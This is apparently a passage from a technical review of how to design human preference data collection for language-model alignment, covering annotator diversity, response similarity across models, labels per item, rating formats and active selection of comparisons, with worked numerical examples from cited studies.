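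Annotators first compared responses to shared prompts and then wrote prompts of their own. The researchers prepared 1,146 shared prompts in English, and professionals translated them into the other languages. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to study individuals. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) analyses both datasets. It used 200 annotators from the English part of Community Alignment with a median of 225 pairs each, about ten times as much data per person as it had from PRISM.

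The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Even so, the pool fell well short of the intended mix. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions and written explanations were in English even when the conversations were in Hindi or Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues picked out subsets totalling 2,215 people that roughly match each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education.

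The shared prompts also avoid some of the subjects where values matter most. Llama generated them under instructions to leave out politics, physical health and emotional health, which would probably exclude the grieving user's message. The annotators' own prompts fill part of this gap, since the annotators were invited to discuss religion, family and politics. All the responses came from one model, so the dataset can reveal only preferences for outlooks that this model could express.

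### How alike different models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of response similarity outside the study of values. They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 real questions and requests with no single right answer, taken from WildChat. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these prompts 50 times each, and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

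Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote exactly the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in their advertisements for an iPhone case, including "sleek, without compromising".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. They measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. About 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling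 method meant to increase variety. Real repetition therefore remains, but a high similarity score alone doesn't show that two responses express the same idea.

Reading the responses for their content gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original metaphors about time, drawn from 43 models, and found that 90% of the metaphors used a river. At that rate, four independent responses would all use a river about two-thirds of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people might favour the river too, and that nobody has made a proper comparison with human writing. They tried a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The human comparison matters less for collecting feedback, because an annotator who sees four river metaphors can't express a preference for a different one, however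 popular rivers are with human writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt to tell a model it was a poet known for startling images increased the embedding diversity of its responses. Among responses that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Developers who want different outlooks should therefore check for them directly instead of relying on embedding diversity. They should also test their own model first, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more variety than the data they are meant to match.

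### Why feedback can make responses more alike

Annotators may cause some of the sameness themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They describe the reward that a model learns from human choices as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\log \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$$

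plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. Here r_true is how good response *y* really is, and π_start is the probability that the starting model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is positive, people reward typical text beyond its merits.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, that annotators had rated equally correct. A response that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating. This may overstate the bias, because equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Typical text may be clearer or better organised, which are good reasons to prefer it.

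Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. Putting this reward into the formula for the model that best balances reward against drift gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where β is the weight of the drift penalty. Suppose the starting model has just two replies for the grieving user, a secular one that it gives 80% of the time and an equally good religious one that it gives 20% of the time. If α equals β, training squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the odds go from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. The religious reply now appears 6% of the time. The chance that a set of four independent responses includes it falls from 59% to 22%, even though no annotator disliked it. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, because the extra labels contain it too.

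*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several responses and their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The table shows the resulting diversity scores on three writing tasks, averaged over several models. A score of 0 means the responses have identical embeddings, and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | One response per call | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
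|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The plain list alone produced 59% to 89% of the improvement. Human raters found the plain list of jokes almost as varied as the list with probabilities, but for stories they saw an improvement only when the model gave probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one prompt. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing the responses together, as in Community Alignment. Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat in smaller models, and very long lists lowered it further, so four or five responses per call is sensible.

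Developers can also filter for diversity after generating the responses. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called DivPO that keeps rare responses for training if their quality is high. But filtering can't add viewpoints that are missing from the generated responses.

### Varying values without varying quality

A preference dataset needs some candidate responses that differ in quality and some that differ in the values they express. For example, if one response recommends introducing a cat and dog slowly and another recommends feeding them together, comparing the two teaches a model to avoid bad advice. Comparing a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user shows which people prefer each one. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality gives clearer labels but tends to leave out comparisons between values.

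When two responses differ in both values and quality, the difference in quality can hide disagreement between annotators. Suppose religious annotators value a religious reply one point more than a secular one, and secular annotators value it one point less. If the replies are equally well written, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of the religious group and 27% of the secular group will choose the religious one. If clumsy writing lowers the religious reply's value by 1.5 points for everyone, the figures fall to 38% and 8%. Most people in both groups now choose the secular reply, so someone reading the pooled data might conclude that few people want religious comfort. Data that identifies each annotator would still show a two-point difference between the groups.

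Models told to represent diverse values may well write clumsy replies of this kind, because they can slip into caricature. In the procrastination example, one of Llama's jointly written replies began by presenting the model as "someone who values productivity". Zhang and colleagues told the model not to use openings such as "As a X" when they collected Community Alignment, which suggests that it had been doing so. Removing the opening doesn't necessarily remove the stereotype. Before paying for thousands of labels, developers could ask a few religious people whether the religious replies are ones they would want to receive.

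Reward models also have trouble with responses that are about equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 quality ratings of single responses and 12,500 preferences between pairs for Infinity-Chat, with 25 people judging each item. Scores from reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating less well when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

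Some of that drop would occur even if the systems were equally accurate everywhere. If average human ratings have a variance of 1 and a reward model's errors also have a variance of 1, the correlation between its scores and the ratings is 0.71. Among responses of similar quality, the ratings might have a variance of only 0.25, and the same errors would lower the correlation to 0.45. The drop still matters in practice, because a reward model will rank nearly equal answers largely by its own errors, and reinforcement learning will then make the top-ranked answer more likely.

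Only some prompts need responses that reflect different values. When GPT-4o sorted 37,426 short English requests for Infinity-Chat, it classed about 70% as open-ended, but values hardly matter for some of these, such as the iPhone advertisement. If a question has one right answer, asking for diverse values may produce wrong answers. Developers can sort their prompts first and ask for different values only where responses reflecting several of them would be acceptable. For the rest, independent responses from models of different strength will provide the differences in quality.

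Annotators should still see some of the model's ordinary responses. A deliberately varied set contains many responses that the final model will rarely write, and pooled training can fail badly when people mostly judge responses like these. Community Alignment includes a default response in its opening turns, which reduces this risk and lets researchers measure how often people prefer the usual answer to the alternatives.

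People can also supply viewpoints that a model leaves out. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country. Participants who found none of the responses suitable could describe the answer they wanted. A developer could do the same with a few hundred annotators and use the best of their answers as candidates, or as examples for the model to follow when it writes the rest.

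## How many people should label each item, and in what form

With a budget of 1,000 labels, a developer can show 1,000 pairs of responses to one person each, or 100 pairs to ten people each. Suppose people split 70 to 30 in favour of response A on one of those pairs. One label matches the majority view 70% of the time, and a majority vote of five people matches it 84% of the time. Measuring the split itself takes many more labels. Ten labels leave a standard error of about 0.14, so seven votes for A could come from a population that is evenly divided or one that is nearly unanimous. Li, Yu and Li (2026) note in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that the expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of independent labels. Halving the standard error therefore takes 40 labels.

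For estimating an average across prompts, labelling more prompts works better than collecting more labels on each one. Suppose 90% of people prefer a new model's answer on half of all prompts and 10% prefer it on the other half. A developer who wants the new model's overall win rate gets a standard error of 1.6 percentage points from 1,000 prompts with one label each, but 4.1 points from 100 prompts with ten labels each, because the result then depends heavily on which 100 prompts are in the sample.

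### When one label per item is enough

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved that, with a large enough budget, a developer comparing two binary classifiers on a test set is most likely to identify the better one by collecting one label per item. A binary classifier is a program that chooses between two answers, such as a reward model that picks the better of two responses. The result applies when the correct answer is whatever most of the annotator population would say and each annotator gives that answer with a probability above one half.

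A rough version of the argument compares what a vote gains with what it costs. If *q* is the accuracy of one label and M_m(*q*) the accuracy of a majority vote of *m*, one label per item is better when

$$\frac{2M_m(q)-1}{2q-1}<\sqrt{m}$$

The left side is how much voting enlarges the better classifier's measured lead. The right side is how much chance variation grows when the same budget covers fewer items. With 70% accurate annotators, a vote of three is right 78% of the time and enlarges the lead by 42%, but labeling a third as many items increases chance variation by 73%. The full proof needs more advanced probability theory and covers only large budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found that one label per item was consistently best.

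The theorem also assumes that label errors don't favour the worse classifier. This assumption could fail if hurried annotators and a poor reward model both rate confident, wrong answers too highly. Voting might then correct enough of the annotators' errors to change the result. The theorem further assumes that voting doesn't improve the labels disproportionately on items that only the better classifier gets right.

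Using one label per item also makes sense only if new items are cheap. By the rough argument above, when labels are 70% accurate, three labels per item become the better choice once preparing an item costs about as much as one label. Preparation costs that high are unlikely for prompts from a chat log but quite possible for legal questions written by lawyers.

The theorem doesn't cover training, but Dorner and Hardt cite two studies that do. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found that, at realistic error rates, fine-tuning language models worked better with more examples labeled once than with fewer examples labeled several times. Sheng and colleagues (2008) found the opposite for some decision trees when labels were very noisy. For preferences that most people share, one label on each of many prompts is a sensible default.

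### When ten or more labels are better

One label per item is a poor choice if the aim is to match the whole range of human answers. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns of disagreement from datasets that included DICES and D3. One model's answers followed the same distribution as people's, and the other's had added noise. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough to tell the models apart on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient total almost always included more than ten labels per item. Measures that compare full distributions of answers gained most from extra labels.

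In these simulations, each model gave as many answers per item as there were human labels, so adding labels also added information about the models. With a reward model that gives each response one fixed score, extra labels would not add this information. Even so, the usual three to five labels per item look like an awkward compromise, because they leave many fewer items labeled but are still too few to measure accurately how people disagree on any one item.

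Developers who collect several labels per item should usually train on all of them rather than on the majority vote. On the 70–30 pair, the majority of five labelers prefers A 84% of the time. A reward model trained on such votes would learn a score gap of about 1.64, instead of the 0.85 that the individual labels imply. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports that models trained on individual labels are better calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities more closely match how often people choose each answer.

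Training on separate labels is not always better than combining them. In a test on credit data with 40% label noise, *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that separate labels worked better only when each item had fewer than 15. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) gives cases where training on combined labels succeeds but training on separate labels fails. Developers can try both methods if they store every label.

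### What a second answer from the same person reveals

When the labels for an item split evenly, people may have chosen at random, or two equal groups may firmly disagree. As the earlier example of repeated questions showed, we can't tell which from one label per person, but we can if each person labels the item twice.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, which is that some people have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Each of these populations would give A 70% of the labels:

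| Population | Labels for A | People who repeat their choice | People who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference and pick at random | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices between A and B reveal only the share of labels for A, however many people answer. Developers can measure lasting disagreement by asking the same people again, and can measure how many people are indifferent by offering a "no preference" option. They need both, because the rate at which people repeat their answers doesn't show how many are indifferent. A repeat rate of 70% could come from a population with some indifferent people, or from one with none, in which half pick A about 94% of the time and the other half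 about 46%.

Sorting individual prompts this way would take far more labels than most developers could afford. With margins like those in their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues' formulas require about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers and 36,000 single labels to guarantee the right diagnosis for one prompt with 95% confidence. Even their simulations used 512 single labels per prompt and at most 64 of each other kind. It is more realistic to compare repeat rates with agreement between people on each prompt, then average the gaps over a whole category, such as religious questions.

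### Overlap between people and depth per person

Ten labels on each of 100 prompts can come from ten people who label every prompt, 100 people who label ten prompts each, or 1,000 people who label one each. All three designs have the same overlap on each prompt, but those with fewer people give more information about each person.

Developers need several people to label the same prompt (overlap) if they want to measure how divided people are on it or compare groups on equal terms. To learn an individual's preferences, they need many labels from that person (depth), and the prompts can differ from person to person. If only ten people label all 100 prompts, an unrepresentative sample affects every prompt in the same way. A thousand people giving one answer each would represent the population better, but developers would learn almost nothing about any one of them.

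*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that if each person chooses only once between two responses, the data can't identify the range of preferences in a population, no matter how many people take part. Having each person choose once among three responses is enough under certain conditions.

Pairwise comparisons can hide disagreement that a choice among three replies reveals. Suppose half the annotators want religious content in the reply to the grieving user and half dislike it equally strongly, and there are three replies: religious, neutral and secular. Each camp scores its preferred reply 3 points above the neutral one on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the neutral one 3 points above the remaining reply. The two camps cancel out, so every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. When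 annotators choose among all three replies together, the religious and secular ones each get about 48% of the choices and the neutral one about 5%, whereas random choice would give each a third.

The proof assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that what people see doesn't depend on their preferences. Community Alignment at least has enough options, since people choose among four responses.

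In practice, the gain from using three-way choices instead of pairs may be small. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. Their method estimated each user's personality while training a separate model for each personality. For the two opposite personalities, the models predicted choices with 58% accuracy when trained on three-way choices, and 52% and 55% when trained on pairs. Models trained with the personalities already known reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, training on three-way choices gave slightly worse results than training on pairs.

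Researchers can also identify one person's preferences from many of that person's pairwise choices, but they need more choices when the reward model has more features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as an open question under what conditions varied preferences can be learned from sparse, conflicting comparisons.

### One model for people who differ

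A developer who wants a single model to maximise people's average reward also needs to know which labels came from the same person. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, with more than one annotator, no method can recover the average reward for every possible population, even from unlimited comparisons. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that linking just two comparisons by the same person allows a partial correction. They train a model to predict both answers together, use it to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and adjust DPO accordingly.

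If people of every type label every item, the average score gap between two responses can be calculated exactly, but the calculation discards the items on which the types disagree. In the earlier pooling example, one group chooses A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. If one person from each group labels the pair, both choose A 18% of the time and both choose B 8% of the time. The logarithm of 18/8 is 0.81, which is the sum of the groups' score gaps, 2.20 and −1.39. Halving it gives the average gap when the groups count equally. This uses only the 26% of cases in which the two people agree. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer must discard every item on which the types disagree.

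They tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average preference rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers redrew the simulated answers for each item until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with people. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data. This requires enough labels from each type, but the types don't have to label the same items.

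### Finding the items that divide people

Extra labels are more useful on a question about religion than on the boiling point of water, so developers would like to predict which items will divide people. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose the Opposition Index, which measures how far ratings fall into two opposing camps:

$$\text{Opposition Index}=2\,\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\,(1-P_{\text{mid}})$$

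The three *P*s are the shares of annotators who gave low, middle and high ratings. If three people call a joke about Donald Trump inoffensive and three call it offensive, the index is 1. If two people answer "no", two "maybe" and two "yes", it is 0.44. On a five-point scale, the two lowest ratings count as low and the two highest as high, so the index measures whether people take opposite sides, regardless of how extreme their ratings are.

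The index is unreliable with few raters. If 80% of people rate a comment low and 20% rate it high, the true value is 0.4, but a sample of five raters will give 0.8 about a quarter of the time.

Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models to predict disagreement from the text alone, using three datasets of ratings for offensive, hateful or toxic language. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45. With a correlation of 0.4, the 20% of items with the highest predicted disagreement would average only about half a standard deviation more actual disagreement than the whole set. For the most divided items, whose actual index was near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Some of those items may have looked divided by chance, and some disagreement depends on who rated the item.

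Predictions of which items people will disagree about are good enough to guide where part of a labelling budget goes, but not to decide which prompts should get only one label. Disagreement may be harder to predict for preference pairs than for single comments, because it depends on how the two responses differ. Developers should divide each item's weight in training among its labels, or divisive items will count for more just because more people labelled them.

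### Choices, rankings and ratings

A pairwise choice is quick but shows only which of two responses a person prefers. Ranking four responses gives the order of all six possible pairs, though it takes longer and one misjudgement can affect several pairs. Ratings can show that both responses are bad, and they let researchers compare responses to different prompts. But people use scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 7.

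These formats can also produce different preferences. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four workers compare the responses in each of 500 pairs from a seven-billion-parameter model, and four others rate each response separately from 1 to 7. The ratings implied a different preference from the direct comparison in 58% of cases. Raters tended to favour denser responses, while people comparing two responses cared more about accuracy.

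The 58% figure includes pairs that were tied in one format but had a winner in the other, as well as reversed preferences. If the three outcomes (a win for either side, or a tie) were equally common and the two formats were unrelated, the formats would disagree 67% of the time. Different people also used each format, and some of them would have disagreed even using the same one. People saw most of the inconsistent pairs as close in quality. A better test would have the same people use both formats, and compare the inconsistency between formats with how often people change their answers within one format.

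The choice of format also affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on rankings from GPT-3.5 and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the results directly, the rankings version improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings version by 5.3. When people rated the results instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who uses the same format to collect feedback and evaluate the model may therefore overestimate the improvement.

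Newer work gives more reason to let annotators declare a tie. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training on rankings, because the standard Bradley–Terry objective can't use them. *TODO*, a method presented at ICLR 2025, extends both the Bradley–Terry model and DPO to learn from ties. Saravanan and colleagues prove that ties also carry information that forced choices hide. However, their "no preference" category combines ties, refusals and responses that people can't compare. Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't decide" would be more useful, because someone who wants a religious reply and sees only secular ones could then reject them all.

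Finer scales are worth keeping when people can use them consistently. In the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues, merging the points of a five-point scale weakened training. Written reasons take longer to collect and are harder to train on, but they can reveal misunderstandings that repeated labels miss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends establishing how strong the preference behind an answer is before deciding how to combine it with others. A sentence of explanation can help show this, although people may invent a reason after choosing.

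### Matching the design to the goal

| Goal | One way to spend 1,000 labels | What to ask for and record |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model on widely shared preferences | 1,000 prompts, one person each | Pairwise choice with a tie option |
| Find which of two reward models better matches majority opinion | 1,000 prompts, one person each | Pairwise choice |
| Measure how people split on particular prompts | 25 prompts, 40 people each | Pairwise choice with a tie option; every individual answer |
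| Compare two groups | 25 prompts, 20 people from each group | The same format for everyone; group membership |
| Separate firm disagreement from indecision | 10 prompts, 50 people each, asked twice | Tie option; annotator identifier; response positions swapped the second time |
| Learn particular people's preferences | 20 people, 50 varied prompts each | Choice among three or four responses; annotator identifier |
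| Estimate the range of preferences in a population | 1,000 people, one choice each | Choice among at least three clearly different responses |
| Find out why people disagree | 50 divisive prompts, 20 people each | Pairwise choice, with written reasons from a few people on each side |

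## Selecting the next item and annotator by algorithm

Developers can settle any of these designs before collecting any labels, or they can use the labels they already have to decide what to label next and who should label it. The second approach, called active selection, aims to avoid paying people for answers that a model could have predicted. According to slides from Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of the annotation cost. Some experiments with language models have found savings of about that size, while others have found much smaller savings or none.

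### The selection loop

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats five steps for each batch of prompts. Several language models write candidate responses to each prompt. A reward model predicts a score for every candidate and estimates how uncertain that score is. A selection rule picks two candidates, and an annotator compares them. The developers then retrain the reward model on all the labels collected so far, so it makes better predictions for the next batch.

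The uncertainty comes from an ensemble of small networks that each score a response using the same language model's representation of the text. The average of the scores is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. If three networks score a response 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the prediction is 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Scores of −1, 1 and 3 give the same prediction but an uncertainty of 2. The networks might disagree this much because the training data contained few similar responses.

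### Uncertainty and coverage

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest selection rule, picks the pair of responses whose predicted scores are closest. A reward model learns little from a label if it already gives one response a 98% chance of being preferred. But a prediction near 50% can mean either that the model was trained on few similar pairs or that people are evenly split. If half of all annotators would choose a religious reply for the grieving user and half a secular one, the prediction should stay near 50% however many labels the developers collect, so the rule may keep selecting the same kind of pair.

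Other rules aim for coverage and look for comparisons unlike those that people have already labelled. The standard example is D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics for planning experiments. It assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the numbers in its embedding. A comparison then gives information only about the features on which the two responses differ. If z is the difference between their features, D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximise

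$$\det\!\Big(I+\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}\Big)$$

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible weights.

Suppose responses have just two features, warmth and detail. A pair that differs by one unit of warmth has z = (1,0), and a pair that differs by one unit of detail has z = (0,1). Two pairs of the first kind give the first determinant below, and one pair of each kind gives the second:

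$$\det\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=3,\qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=4$$

D-optimal design therefore chooses one of each. A pair that barely differs, with z = (0.1, 0), would raise the determinant only from 1 to 1.01. The formula uses features of the text and contains no information about annotators. If the embeddings of a religious and a secular reply are close together, D-optimal design will rank that comparison near the bottom, even though annotators would disagree about it.

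The formula contains no labels either, so developers can choose every pair before collecting any labels. They can also multiply each term by p(1−p), where p is the current predicted probability that the first response will win, and update their choices as labels arrive. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so it favours pairs with predictions near 50%. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists earlier work on both approaches. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, extended optimal design to annotators who rank several responses at once.

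These old methods work well for reward models. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three models of two to eight billion parameters. Two classical design methods, applied to the features in the model's last layer, gave the best and most stable results.

### A rule that uses both

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a large margin of error doesn't matter if the likely winner is the same across the whole range. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

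$$D(z)-|\hat{\theta}^{\top}z|$$

where D(z) is the margin of error and the second term is the size of the predicted gap between the two scores. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | Predicted gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.25 to 0.35 | 0.25 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose pair 3. A rule based on the margin alone would choose pair 1, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair 2.

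In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on the margin alone. They consider a problem with *d* separate comparisons, where one has a small true gap ε and the others have a gap of 1. The number of labels needed grows as d/ε² for the margin rule and as d + 1/ε² for theirs. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the margin rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

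They tested the rule on human choices from HH-RLHF, collecting 50 labels at a time because waiting for each label before choosing the next is impractical. Their reward model was a single linear layer on fixed embeddings. On average over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out choices more accurately when the new rule selected its training data than when random selection, D-optimal design or any of three other methods did. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but almost caught up.

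Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the picks with two larger reward models. The new rule did better than all five alternatives, including random selection, but its lead over D-optimal design was comparatively small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

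Their goal of finding the winner of every pair also suits some questions better than others. A 51–49 split corresponds to a gap of only 0.04, so identifying the majority would take hundreds of times as many labels as for a 73–27 split. For a question about values, it is more useful for the developers to know that people are almost evenly divided than to know which side is slightly ahead.

### Choosing pairs with a large quality gap

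Melikidze and colleagues do almost the opposite and look for pairs in which one response is probably much better. They build on the idea that a model learns more from the difference between two responses than from the quality of either. The candidate responses come from 30 open models in 12 families, each given a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest.

Two proposed rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, choose which responses to pair. DeltaUCB pairs the response whose score could plausibly be highest with the one whose score could plausibly be lowest. DRTS draws each response's score at random from the reward model's plausible range. It pairs the highest-scoring response in one draw with the lowest-scoring response in another.

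Melikidze and colleagues applied each rule to the same UltraFeedback prompts, with one pair per prompt. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each model improved on its starting point. They treat differences of at least 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward model column as significant.

| Selection rule | Responses to judge per prompt | DPO, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
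|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better DPO model than 60,000 random pairs, hence the claim that the method needs as little as one-sixth of the data. At the earlier estimate of $1.30 per human comparison, labelling 50,000 fewer pairs would save $65,000. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset collected without active selection, a smaller reduction in data. Random pairs also worked well for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more there than a gap in quality.

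The best DPO result came from a fixed rule that needs no labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Much of the benefit for DPO therefore seems to come from the gap in quality between the two responses, which developers can sometimes get without active selection. But the fixed rule did badly on reward models, and its performance dropped with two other training methods, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

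A language model supplied all the labels by rating each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Because there was only one judge, the experiment can't show how the rules work when people disagree. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality also tends to leave out comparisons between values, so developers who want those comparisons would need to reserve part of the budget for them.

The method also reduces labelling but requires more computing, because 30 models have to answer each prompt to produce one pair. Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which models should answer, but haven't tested this.

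### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Melikidze and colleagues label a pair for every prompt. Developers can also skip prompts that are unlikely to teach the model much. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* proposes measuring, for each prompt, how much the predicted preference varies between pairs of responses:

$$\text{preference variance}(x)=\mathrm{Var}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

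Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. In practice, developers generate about five responses to the prompt, score them with an existing reward model, and calculate the variance over all the pairs. The maximum variance is 0.25. Three responses with scores of 3, 0 and 0 have a variance of about 0.14, and three with scores of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 have a variance of about 0.001. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because the answers are similar, while "How to hack a computer?" may have a higher one because it can produce both refusals and instructions.

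The theoretical argument is that a prompt's effect on the model in DPO training is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Prompts with low variance therefore have little effect, but those with high variance may also have little effect. Because of the cube root, the limits differ less than the variances do. In the example above, the variances differ by a factor of about 110, but the limits by a factor of only about five.

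The gains were modest. Across two models and two datasets, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points in length-adjusted win rate. Training on the best tenth of the prompts gave an unadjusted win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the whole set. That experiment didn't include a random tenth, so we can't tell how much of the result came from choosing the right prompts and how much from training on fewer. The paper also describes the UltraFeedback labels as human, although Melikidze and colleagues class that dataset as synthetic, with scores from an AI judge.

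Preference variance measures how widely one reward model's scores vary across responses to a prompt, not how much people disagree. If the reward model gives religious and secular replies the same score, the grieving user's prompt will have a low preference variance and may be dropped, even if annotators disagree strongly about it.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model in training writes new candidate responses, receives labels on them, and updates before writing more. The active method first chose the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The models had up to seven billion parameters and were trained on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with AI judges and reward models of varying strength as annotators.

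Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection did better for all three models tested:

| Model | Win rate, random selection | Win rate, active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

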